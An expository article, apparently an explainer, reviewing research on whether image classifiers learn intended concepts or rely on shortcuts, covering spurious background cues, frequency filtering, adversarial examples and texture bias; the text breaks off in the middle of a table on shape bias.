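# Common sense and core concepts in neural networks: do learned classifiers understand the task?

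## What would it be for a classifier to learn the concept behind its labels?

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It might label a photograph "cow" or "camel", or a group of stones in the board game Go "captured" or "safe". The classic design for images is the convolutional neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled examples. Such networks can match people's accuracy on large collections of test photographs and still fail on a picture that a child finds easy, such as a cow on a beach. Critics often attribute this to a lack of common sense, meaning roughly the background knowledge that lets a person see at once that grass isn't part of what makes an animal a cow.

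The complaint raises the question of whether a network has learned the intended concept or only some of the properties that go with it. The intended concept is what the people who choose the labels want them to mark in the world, such as being a cow or being a captured group. The network gets only pictures and labels, and many properties of a picture go along with the label "cow" without having anything to do with cows.

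Philosophers do not agree on what a concept is. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids the dispute by asking what concepts do. Someone who has a concept can tell fairly reliably which things it applies to, and can carry out tasks that depend on it. Both abilities come in degrees. A child may add positive numbers correctly but make mistakes when one is negative. A network that labels cows correctly in meadows but not on beaches might likewise have part of the concept, or it might have none of it, and its accuracy in meadows does not settle which.

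### From pixels to a label

The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A convolutional network (CNN) processes the grid with filters, small blocks of weights that it applies in the same way at every position. For example, a 3×3 filter for a greyscale image might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. At each position the network multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels underneath and adds up the products. On a patch of even brightness the terms cancel and the sum is 0. Where dark pixels (value 0) on the left meet bright ones (value 1) on the right, the sum is 3. The filter therefore marks vertical edges of this kind wherever they occur. Training sets the weights, and the filters in the early layers of trained networks often end up close to the edge detectors that engineers used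 to design by hand.

Each layer has many filters, and their outputs form new grids for the next layer's filters to work on. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a typical network of this type, with 3×3 filters throughout and up to 19 layers of weights. After each layer, the network replaces negative sums with zero. Without some step like this, the layers together would compute one big weighted sum, and adding more of them would not make the network more capable.

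Depth also widens the part of the picture on which a unit (one output at one position) can depend. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines a unit's receptive field as all the earlier elements that may affect its value. In the first layer, that is a patch of 3×3 pixels. A unit in the second layer combines nine neighbouring patches, so it depends on 5×5 pixels, and one in the third layer depends on 7×7. Pooling layers widen the field faster. They keep only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the grid in each direction, so a 3×3 layer after the first pooling adds four pixels to the field's width instead of two. After five poolings, Simonyan and Zisserman's network passes the result to three final layers whose units draw on all positions. The last layer produces a score for each of 1,000 labels, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up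 to one.

So the late units receive information from the whole animal, but they may not depend on it. The design allows the final scores to reflect either the arrangement of head, legs and body or a tally of small patches of hide and grass.

### What the labels leave open

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training procedure takes a batch of pictures, works out which small change in each weight would lower the average loss, makes that change, and repeats. Simonyan and Zisserman ran 370,000 of these steps, each on 256 pictures from a training set of 1.3 million.

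A network of this size, with well over 100 million weights, can memorise many pictures, so developers hold some back from training as a test set. Normally they shuffle the collection and split it at random. The test pictures then come from the training distribution, which means they show the same kinds of cases, with the same frequencies, as the training data. Developers split the data this way because accuracy on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on all further pictures from that distribution. The estimate is also precise. With 50,000 test pictures and an accuracy of 76%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points.

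The test score no longer gives any assurance when the kinds of cases or their frequencies change between training and use, which is called distribution shift. Shuffling the data also throws away information that would help. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the NIST collection of handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST, the popular version of the collection, mixes the writers evenly between the training and test sets. This makes the two sets alike, but it hides which properties of a "7" stay the same from one writer to the next.

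The central difficulty is logical and would remain even with perfect optimisation. Suppose two rules, f and g, give the same answer on every training picture. The training loss is an average of terms that each depend only on a rule's answer and the label, so it is the same for f and g, and lowering it cannot favour one over the other. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) make the strong general claim that infinitely many functions perfectly fit any fixed training set.

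An ordinary test set rarely helps, because it tends to lack the same cases as the training set. If f and g disagree on one picture in 10,000, a random training set of 2,000 pictures has an 82% chance of containing no such picture, and so does a test set of 2,000. When the training set has none, which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favor one rule over another when both fit the data.

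*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a network that fits its labels without learning the concept behind them. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and category, so it had learned position. This network had separate weights for every pixel. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have learned the position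 rule. The training pictures don't determine the intended rule for either network, so this difference comes from the architecture.

On real photographs, a difference smaller than a change of design can affect what a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of a standard convolutional network on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed. On the ordinary test pictures, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two copies also disagreed on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary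 pictures of the same categories. The disagreement figure is weaker evidence than the spread in accuracy, since networks that are mostly wrong have many ways to differ. The spread is better evidence that the copies had learned rules that differed in ways the ordinary test did not detect.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pictures of cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 pictures of camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" ignores the animal, but it gets 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures right and will score about 95% on any test set with the same proportions. On a test set where 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, the same rule scores 5%.

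| Rule | Ordinary test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 5% |
| Animal's shape, always legible | 100% | 100% |
| Animal's shape, misread in 7% of pictures | 93% | 93% |

If the animal is always recognisable, the 100 pictures with the unusual background do give a reason to prefer the shape rule. A network can lower its loss on those pictures by learning the shape of a cow, or by memorising them as 100 exceptions. If the developer's pictures had shown every cow on grass and every camel on sand, the two rules would have exactly the same loss.

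The last row of the table describes a harder case, in which some animals are small, blurred or half hidden, so the best available reading of shape is wrong 7% of the time, whatever the background. Of the 50 cows on sand, 46.5 on average will look like cows, but so will 7% of the 950 camels on sand, or 66.5. Camels therefore make up 59% of the pictures that show a cow-like shape on sand. The most accurate rule for this distribution follows the background and ignores the shape, and it scores 5% once the proportions reverse. This can happen without any fault in the training procedure, because the classifier has learned the most accurate rule for its data, while the developer wanted one that tells cows from camels on any background.

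D'Amour and colleagues separate these two situations. In the first, the accidental cue improves accuracy on the training distribution, so every well-trained network should show the same defect. The natural remedy is to reweight the data or collect it differently. In the second, the data support the intended rule and its rivals equally well, and training produces one of them more or less arbitrarily. A developer then has to look for something that makes the learner prefer the intended rule, and test directly whether it has learned that rule.

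Telling cows from camels is the field's standard illustration, and many papers report it as an experiment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* explicitly introduces it as a thought experiment and cites *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) for the problem. In that paper, Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed three photographs of cows to a commercial image tagger. The tagger returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for a cow in a pasture. For one on a beach, its top five tags were about water and the seashore, and for another, the closest tag was "mammal". The test included no camels, and the researchers trained no network on cows, but *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) credits them with a convolutional network for telling camels from cows.

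Beery and colleagues used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at 20 fixed places in the American Southwest to train and test a convolutional network that recognised 15 kinds of animal. The network mislabelled 19% of new pictures from places in its training data and 41% of pictures from unfamiliar places in the same region. When the researchers cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, the error still rose from 8% to 20%, which suggests that the scenery doesn't explain the whole gap. But cropping leaves some of the background and doesn't remove differences in lighting or camera type. These 2018 results show that the change of place increased this network's errors, but not which properties of the pictures were responsible.

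An older story has even less evidence behind it. An army trains a neural network to spot tanks among trees, and it works perfectly until someone takes new photographs. The original pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) still tells this as an anecdote about a real team. Gwern Branwen collected dozens of versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and judges the story a legend, because nobody cites a primary source and the versions disagree about the decade, the country, the kind of tank and which pictures were sunny. The story probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalls asking a speaker in the early 1960s, when he suggested that a tank-detecting network had only learned to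 tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed his suggestion. Branwen does give real examples of this kind of failure, including one from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed insect specimens in alcohol one species at a time. The classifier relied on the pattern of bubbles, which differed from day to day.

### Core features and surface cues

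A core feature, such as a cow's build, is a property of the input that belongs to the intended concept and predicts the label wherever the concept applies. A surface cue, such as grass, predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of the concept. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on surface cues. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by their results, as rules that succeed on the ordinary test but fail on data that differ systematically from it. The two definitions mostly pick out the same rules, but a rule that relies on surface cues can go unnoticed for years if nobody tests it on such data.

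Animal psychologists have long faced the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story about laboratory rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, although rats see colour poorly. Such cases led psychologists to the maxim that one should not credit an animal with a higher ability when a simpler process would explain its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same caution when interpreting high test scores.

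The distinction is usually formalized by calling each source of data, such as a country, a camera or a season, an environment. The probability of the label given a core feature is the same in every environment, while the probability given a surface cue varies. In the invented example, P(cow | grass) is 0.95 in the ordinary pictures and 0.05 in the reversed ones, while P(cow | cow's build) is 1 in both, provided the build is legible. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this into a method. In their version of the example, 80% of the cows in one environment stand on grass and 90% in another, and this small difference shows that grass is a surface cue. Pooling the pictures loses that evidence, but if the environments are kept separate, a learner can search for an internal description of the picture on which a single classifier is the best one in every environment.

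The formal version is useful but doesn't fully capture the idea of a concept. A property that carries no information about the label passes the test, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, so a core feature must be predictive as well as invariant. A cue also passes if its link to the label happens to hold in all the environments studied. If every farm in both countries put yellow tags in its cows' ears, the tags would count as a core feature. And a true core feature can fail if the network reads it imperfectly. Suppose again that 7% of animals look like the wrong species. With equal numbers of cows and camels, an animal that looks like a cow is one 93% of the time. In a region where only one animal in ten is a cow, that drops to 60%, although nothing about cows has changed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which the method of Arjovsky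 and colleagues picks an invariant rule that does worse in new environments than another invariant rule would.

The division into core and surface is also too coarse for some features. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes and lists four kinds of feature it might use. The first are definitional features, such as the overall shape, which make the thing what it is. The second are cues that make a label more likely and that people also use, such as shoelaces or the pleats of a sweater. The third are cues that are just as real but that people don't use, such as fine textures that may be typical of sweaters everywhere. The fourth are spurious features, which are peculiar to the data set, such as a colour or background that happened to be common in the pictures. On Freiesleben's reading of the evidence, networks may use all four, and he suspects that the useful features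 people ignore far outnumber the ones they use.

The texture of a sweater is part of the object and may predict the label as reliably as the shape does, so by the formal test it looks like a core feature. But someone who expects the network to recognise sweaters as people do will call it a surface cue. Much of the disagreement over what image classifiers have learned is about features like this.

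### Four claims

The claim that a network "has learned what a cow is" may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

One is that the network represents the concept. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a network computes from an input before it answers. A network represents the concept of a cow if something in this pattern tracks whether a cow is present, on grass or off it. A researcher can check this by recording the activity for many pictures. A network might pass this test even if it bases its answers entirely on the grass.

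Another is that the network uses the concept in its decision. Recording is not enough to show this, so the researcher has to remove or alter the relevant part of the activity and see whether the labels change. Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if its activity goes with the concept and it also plays a role in the prediction. Treating these conditions separately lets us describe a network that meets only one of them.

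A further claim is that the network's rule holds outside the training distribution. The evidence for this is accuracy under a distribution shift, as in the reversed test. A network that relies on the texture of cowhide could do well on beaches without having learned what a cow is, and one that uses the animal's build could fail at night, when the build is hard to see. The claim also means little until someone names the shift. Bell and Wang observe that every correlation breaks in some distribution, so no rule can hold in all of them, and that researchers rarely specify which distributions they mean.

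The most demanding claim is that the network's concept matches the human one, so that it groups the same things together for the same reasons. In their survey of 287 papers on spurious correlations, Bell and Wang found that 44% objected to them because they fail to generalise, 36% because they are irrelevant to the task, 28% because they do harm, and 18% because a person would not use them (some papers gave several reasons). Only 4% used statisticians' causal definition of "spurious". A match with people is also hard to define, since findings about human visual perception differ between societies, and developers do not always want one. In medical imaging, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, the aim may be to do better than people.

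## Do image classifiers rely on surface statistics?

People can see and name some surface cues, such as the grass behind a cow. Others may be statistical properties of the whole picture, such as the balance between fine detail and broad areas of light and dark.

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, tried to measure how far convolutional networks depend on surface statistics. Such networks labelled new test pictures very accurately, yet tiny changes designed to mislead them made them fail on pictures that people still recognised easily. Jo and Bengio took these failures as a serious reason to doubt that the networks had learned high-level concepts. To explain how networks without such concepts could generalise so well, they hypothesised that training and test pictures share enough superficial cues for a network to do well on both.

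To test this, researchers must change the statistics of the pictures but keep the objects recognisable. An earlier experiment used photographic negatives, on which networks do badly, but people find negatives hard to recognise too. Jo and Bengio filtered the pictures instead.

### Filtering out frequencies

Any picture is mathematically equivalent to a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad stripes, or low spatial frequencies, carry the gradual changes from light to dark, and narrow stripes, or high frequencies, carry sharp edges and fine detail. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the picture contains. For one colour channel X of a 32×32 picture, the formula is

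F(X)[k, l] = (1/32) Σ X[w, h] · e^(−2πi(wk + hl)/32)

where the sum runs over all 1,024 pixels, k and l pick out the wave, and i is the square root of −1. Jo and Bengio multiplied each of the 1,024 results by either 1 or 0, according to a grid called a mask, and then transformed the picture back. Low frequencies dominate natural photographs, so a mask can delete many waves and still leave a recognisable object.

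They used two masks. The radial mask keeps only the low frequencies. If the lowest frequency sits at the centre of the grid, the mask is

M(i, j) = 1 if √((i − 16)² + (j − 16)²) ≤ r, and 0 otherwise

where i and j are now the row and column. For SVHN, a collection of house numbers cut from street photographs, they set r to 4.25, which keeps about 6% of the waves. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks, they set it to 11, which keeps about 37%. The random mask sets each entry to 0 with probability 0.1. They drew it once for each collection and applied it to every picture, with separate entries for red, green and blue.

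Jo and Bengio then trained networks of 92 and 200 layers, each on one version of the training set, and tested each network on all three versions of the test set. The table gives the error rates of the 200-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The gap is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates in each row.

| Training pictures | Unfiltered test | Low-frequency test | Randomly filtered test | Gap (points) |
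|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% | 18.2 |
| Low-frequency | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% | 10.7 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% | 28.3 |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 1.9 |

A network trained on ordinary pictures made more than four times as many errors on test pictures with the high frequencies removed. The gaps in error rate between versions of the test pictures were smaller on SVHN, at most 7.9 points. Extra depth made little difference; on CIFAR-10, going from 92 to 200 layers narrowed the gap for ordinary training from 20.2 to 18.2 points and left the largest gap at 28.3. Training on all three versions of the pictures together nearly closed the gap.

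### What the gap can establish

Jo and Bengio conclude that deep convolutional networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. They assume that the filters leave the objects recognisable, and support this with sample pictures, but they don't measure how accurately people label the filtered pictures. If the filters had destroyed the information needed for the label, the errors would be weak evidence about what the networks had learned. But that is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the table shows that a network trained on low-frequency pictures gets only 7% of them wrong. Most of the information is still there, and the network trained on ordinary pictures fails to use it.

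That failure is weaker evidence that the network lacks the concept. It still labels 77% of the low-frequency pictures correctly, where guessing would get 10%, so it keeps most of its performance without the high frequencies. It may also use the right property but detect it poorly. Suppose a network recognises a ship by its outline and finds the outline with filters tuned to sharp edges. Blurring the picture weakens those filters' response, so the network makes errors even though its rule relies on a core feature. A rule based on image statistics would also produce errors, so the experiment can't show which kind of rule the network uses.

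The last row of the table is also open to dispute. Jo and Bengio doubt that adding filtered copies to the training set, a form of data augmentation, teaches a network the concept. They think it far more likely that the network becomes superficially robust to these particular filters, and that some other alteration could open a new gap. A critic can answer that this makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, since any gap is taken as support for it but closing a gap isn't taken as evidence against it. On each version of the test set, the network trained on all three versions came within half a point of the network trained on that version alone. It had therefore found a rule that works with or without the high frequencies, which is part of what one would expect of a system that had the concept. Jo and Bengio tested it only on the versions it was trained on, so their results don't show how it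 would handle a new filter.

They also warn that comparing a network's generalisation with a person's is unfair, because people see objects in many kinds of lighting, from many viewpoints and often half hidden. A person has already had something like augmented training, which includes seeing things blurred by distance or fog. So when people recognise the filtered pictures and a network doesn't, the difference may come from the range of pictures each has learned from. The small gap after training on all three versions fits this explanation.

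### Detail that people barely see

The filtering experiment shows that networks are sensitive to high frequencies, but it doesn't show that high frequencies alone can determine a label. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) looked for such cases in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split CIFAR-10 pictures into a low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original to a person, and a high-frequency part, which a person can barely make out. They show eight pictures for which an 18-layer network labelled the original and the high-frequency part correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly.

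People label images by what they can see, but the loss doesn't restrict the network to the spatial frequencies people can see. A fine pattern that correlates with the label "ship" can also do so in new images, so using it is different from memorising the training set.

But the eight pictures are selected examples, and a broader test by Wang and colleagues limits what they can show. The researchers trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of each picture, then tested them on ordinary pictures. The low-frequency networks scored between 62% and 77%, depending on where the researchers divided low from high. The high-frequency networks scored between 9% and 20%, when random guessing would give 10%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the high-frequency networks, because ordinary pictures also contain low frequencies, which those networks never saw in training. Even so, the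 results do not support the idea that a network's accuracy depends mainly on invisible detail. Wang and colleagues also found that a network trained on ordinary pictures learns low-frequency patterns first and high-frequency ones later, as it reduces its remaining errors.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed or constructed to make a network err. Buckner (2020) reviews well-known cases in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. In one, a change too small to see made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. In another, a face-recognition system identified a man wearing glasses with a specially printed pattern as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

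The usual attack adjusts the picture in the way that training adjusts the weights. An attacker with access to the network keeps the weights fixed, works out which small change to each pixel would raise the loss, makes those changes, and repeats, keeping the total change below a limit. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label.

Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect because they add up over many pixels. Suppose the score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a 32×32 colour picture, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. An attacker adds 0.03, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, to every number with a positive weight and subtracts 0.03 from every number with a negative weight. Each change is hard to see, but together they raise the score by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 9. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel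 out.

Real networks are not simple weighted sums, and this arithmetic doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A change computed to make one network misclassify an image often works on another network with a different architecture and training data, and the second network often gives the same wrong label. This would be very surprising if adversarial examples depended only on accidents of one network's weights.

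### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial changes exploit patterns that predict the label in ordinary pictures. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every picture. Suppose the average is 0.3 and an invisible change can lower y·f(x) by 0.5 in every picture. The average under attack is then −0.2, so the feature now points to the wrong label on average. Ordinary training can still use such a feature, because it helps predict the labels of unaltered pictures.

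To test whether useful but non-robust features exist in real photographs, the researchers built a training set in which, as nearly as they could manage, nothing else predicted the label:

1. They trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. It labelled 95.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly.
2. For each training picture, they picked a target label at random.
3. They changed the picture slightly until the network gave it the target label. If the change is spread evenly over the picture, it comes to less than 1% of the brightness range per pixel value.
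4. They stored the changed picture with the target label. To a person, the result might be an ordinary picture of a dog with the label "cat".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels, and tested it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures right. The same procedure gave 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories.

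This design might leak a little visible information into the labels, because some pictures are easier to push towards certain labels. So Ilyas and colleagues ran a stricter version in which they always pushed a picture towards the next label on the list, and every picture of a cat was labelled "deer". A network that learned from the visible objects would call cats "deer" on the ordinary test and score close to zero. The network they trained scored 43.7%. It scored only 16.2% when they shifted the test labels in the same way, which would reward a network for following the visible objects.

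Another control used a network that had gone through adversarial training. In this method, each training step first searches for the small change that most increases the loss on a picture, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. The resulting network responds much less to non-robust features, so changes computed to mislead it should contain few of them. A new network trained on pictures changed in this way, again with shifted labels, scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, which shows that it had learned to recognize the visible objects but under the wrong names.

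In a second experiment, the researchers used an adversarially trained network to construct pictures that mainly kept the features it relied on, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network classified 85.4% of unchanged test pictures correctly, about ten points below normal. When the test pictures were altered slightly to fool it, it got 48.2% right, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original pictures. Only the training pictures had changed, which suggests that part of the vulnerability comes from patterns in the data.

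Eric Wallace objected in a published comment that the changed pictures in the first experiment only passed on to the new network what the original network had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues accept this description, but reply that only non-robust features could have passed from one network to the other. The reply seems right for the version with shifted labels, where the visible content points to the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that their account doesn't cover every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer between networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights, and distinguishes them from examples that use features of the data.

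### Real patterns or artefacts

Ilyas and colleagues prefer to interpret the non-robust features as real patterns in the photographs that people happen not to use. On this view, there is no more reason for a classifier to use a tail or a pair of ears than any other property that predicts the label equally well, and its apparent mistakes reflect a human standard of similarity that nobody gave it. The two networks trained on the mislabelled data also scored 55% (random labels) and 44% (shifted labels) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected separately, which is some evidence that the patterns are not specific to one set of pictures.

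Buckner argues that besides signal and noise there are artefacts, patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument that records or processes it. A lens flare in a photograph is a useful guide to where the light is coming from, but its shape and colour depend largely on the lens. Buckner also describes a stay in Germany during which flickering sunlight in one forest reliably brought on a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. The aura occurred nowhere else during the stay, so it was a perfect sign of cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but it wasn't a feature of the forest. The patterns that networks use might likewise be products of how they process pictures and still predict the label.

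This is a serious alternative because it fits the main result of the experiment with mislabelled pictures. An artefact that appears regularly when a network processes pictures of ships would help the next network recognise ships. High accuracy shows that a pattern is predictive, which is true on both readings, but not where the pattern comes from.

But a pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us, and Buckner counts those contrasts as real. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose, since a film director may want lens flares. People can also pick up some of what the networks respond to. In one experiment that Buckner discusses, people guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of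 them.

Buckner connects the problem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", if that word means green before some future date and blue afterwards. The evidence fits both descriptions, so something else must explain why we expect the next emerald to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike, and that this sense served our ancestors well. A network has no such history, and its inductive bias may favour properties that we would never consider. Quine's answer gives us a reason to trust our own categories, but it doesn't prove that the network's will fail.

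Buckner suggests applying many different learning methods to the same data, because a pattern that turns up under all of them is less likely to be a product of any one. Ilyas and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. This suggests that the networks share features, but similar networks with similar training could also share artefacts. Buckner also suggests intervening, because a real property of an object should have effects that we can produce or prevent by changing it, whereas medicine that stops the aura changes nothing in the forest.

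The network's concept of a ship differs from the human one whether the patterns are real or artefacts. If they are real and hold wherever there are ships, the network may have learned something true about pictures of ships that people don't know, as it might with a typical texture. If they are artefacts, its success depends on the camera, the image format and the network's own design, and could end when one of these changes.

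### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial examples remain a problem, although defences have improved a great deal. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), the standard test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks used for the public RobustBench ranking. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 adversarially trained networks from that ranking, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust one for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of unchanged pictures correctly, and 75.3% when the attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In 2019, Wang and colleagues used a simpler attack of about the same strength, under which an ordinary network labelled 0.3% of pictures correctly and an adversarially trained one labelled 40.3% correctly.

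The protection lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel puts the best ordinary network for CIFAR-10 at 99.5%, about six points above the most robust network. On ImageNet, the robust networks score 8.5 points lower on average than networks of the same architecture with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts such a drop, because adversarial training makes a network give up features that help on ordinary pictures.

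Robustness to one kind of change also doesn't necessarily carry over to others, as Jo and Bengio suspected. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tried nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models, and the models' worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. The ranking's percentages therefore apply only to the type and size of change that its attacks make. Other attacks, such as those that defeat strong Go programs, have to be tested separately.

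A robust network might still be closer to the human concept, since it relies less on patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers. Two were convolutional networks and two were transformers, a newer design in which each patch of the picture can use information directly from every other patch. The researchers used an image generator to search for pictures that two classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "garbage truck". They produced 1,008 pictures, and 60 people chose between the two labels, with ten judgements for each picture.

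Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The average has to be 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers and each human choice agrees with exactly one of them. But a classifier with human-like categories would have agreed with people more often than the others did, and none of the four did significantly better than chance. By comparison, the majority answer among the other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time.

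The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These strange pictures were selected because classifiers disagree about them, so the 14-point difference doesn't measure how often the classifiers would differ from people on ordinary photographs. Among the 17, Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between robustness to attack and agreement with people, though they could easily have missed a weak one with so few classifiers.

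## Do image classifiers recognise objects by their shape?

People can recognise a bull in a cave painting with no realistic texture, natural colour or background, because shape is the most important cue in human object recognition. Many researchers assumed that convolutional networks also rely on shape, combining edges into parts such as wheels, and then the parts into a car. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) supported this view with networks trained only to label photographs. The networks were sensitive to small differences in shape and could account for people's judgements of shape in several standard tests.

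But "shape" can mean local shape or global shape. Local shape is the form of small parts and edges, such as the claw of a hammer. Global shape is the arrangement of the parts into a whole. A network could detect claws, handles and wheels very well without using their arrangement. Texture is a pattern that looks much the same all over a surface, like fur or brickwork. Two studies from 2018 investigated which of these the networks use.

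### Scrambled and jagged silhouettes

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, removed the normal surface of objects but kept their shape. They tested two networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet: AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, and VGG-19, a 19-layer network designed by Simonyan and Zisserman. The researchers mostly used a lenient score, common for ImageNet, that counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five most probable labels.

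By that standard, VGG-19 recognised 2 of 20 glass figurines, 2 of 40 outline drawings and 20 of 40 black silhouettes. People had no trouble with any of these. When the researchers made the silhouettes white on a black background, the network's count fell from 20 to 7, although the shapes were identical.

The black silhouettes differ only in their contours, so a network that gets half of them right must be using some information about shape. To find out whether that information was local or global, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised, including a camel, a hammer and a violin, and altered them in two ways. In one version they rearranged the parts but kept most of the local edges. VGG-19 still recognised five of the six, while people named only 23% after a one-second look and 37% with unlimited time. In the other version they kept the overall shape but gave it a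 sawtooth edge. People named 92% of these after one second and 97% with unlimited time. VGG-19 recognised none, and its answers often included curly-haired dogs such as poodles.

Six pictures are very few, and the researchers had picked ones that the network already got right. The comparison on the scrambled silhouettes also favours the network, which had five guesses while people wrote down one name. The participants also pointed out that a scrambled camel is not really a camel. But the lenient scoring can't explain why the network failed on all six jagged silhouettes. The conclusion that the network has no access to global shape at all is weaker. On average it gave the correct label 2.3 times as much probability for the original silhouettes as for the scrambled ones, so either the arrangement had some effect or the scrambling had also damaged some local edges.

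Baker and colleagues also describe what they call the latency problem. A network that classifies by texture when texture and shape conflict may still have shape information that the texture overrides. This matters for the other 2018 study, which relied entirely on such conflicts.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made these 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures, in 16 categories, using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

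The study's measure, shape bias, is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
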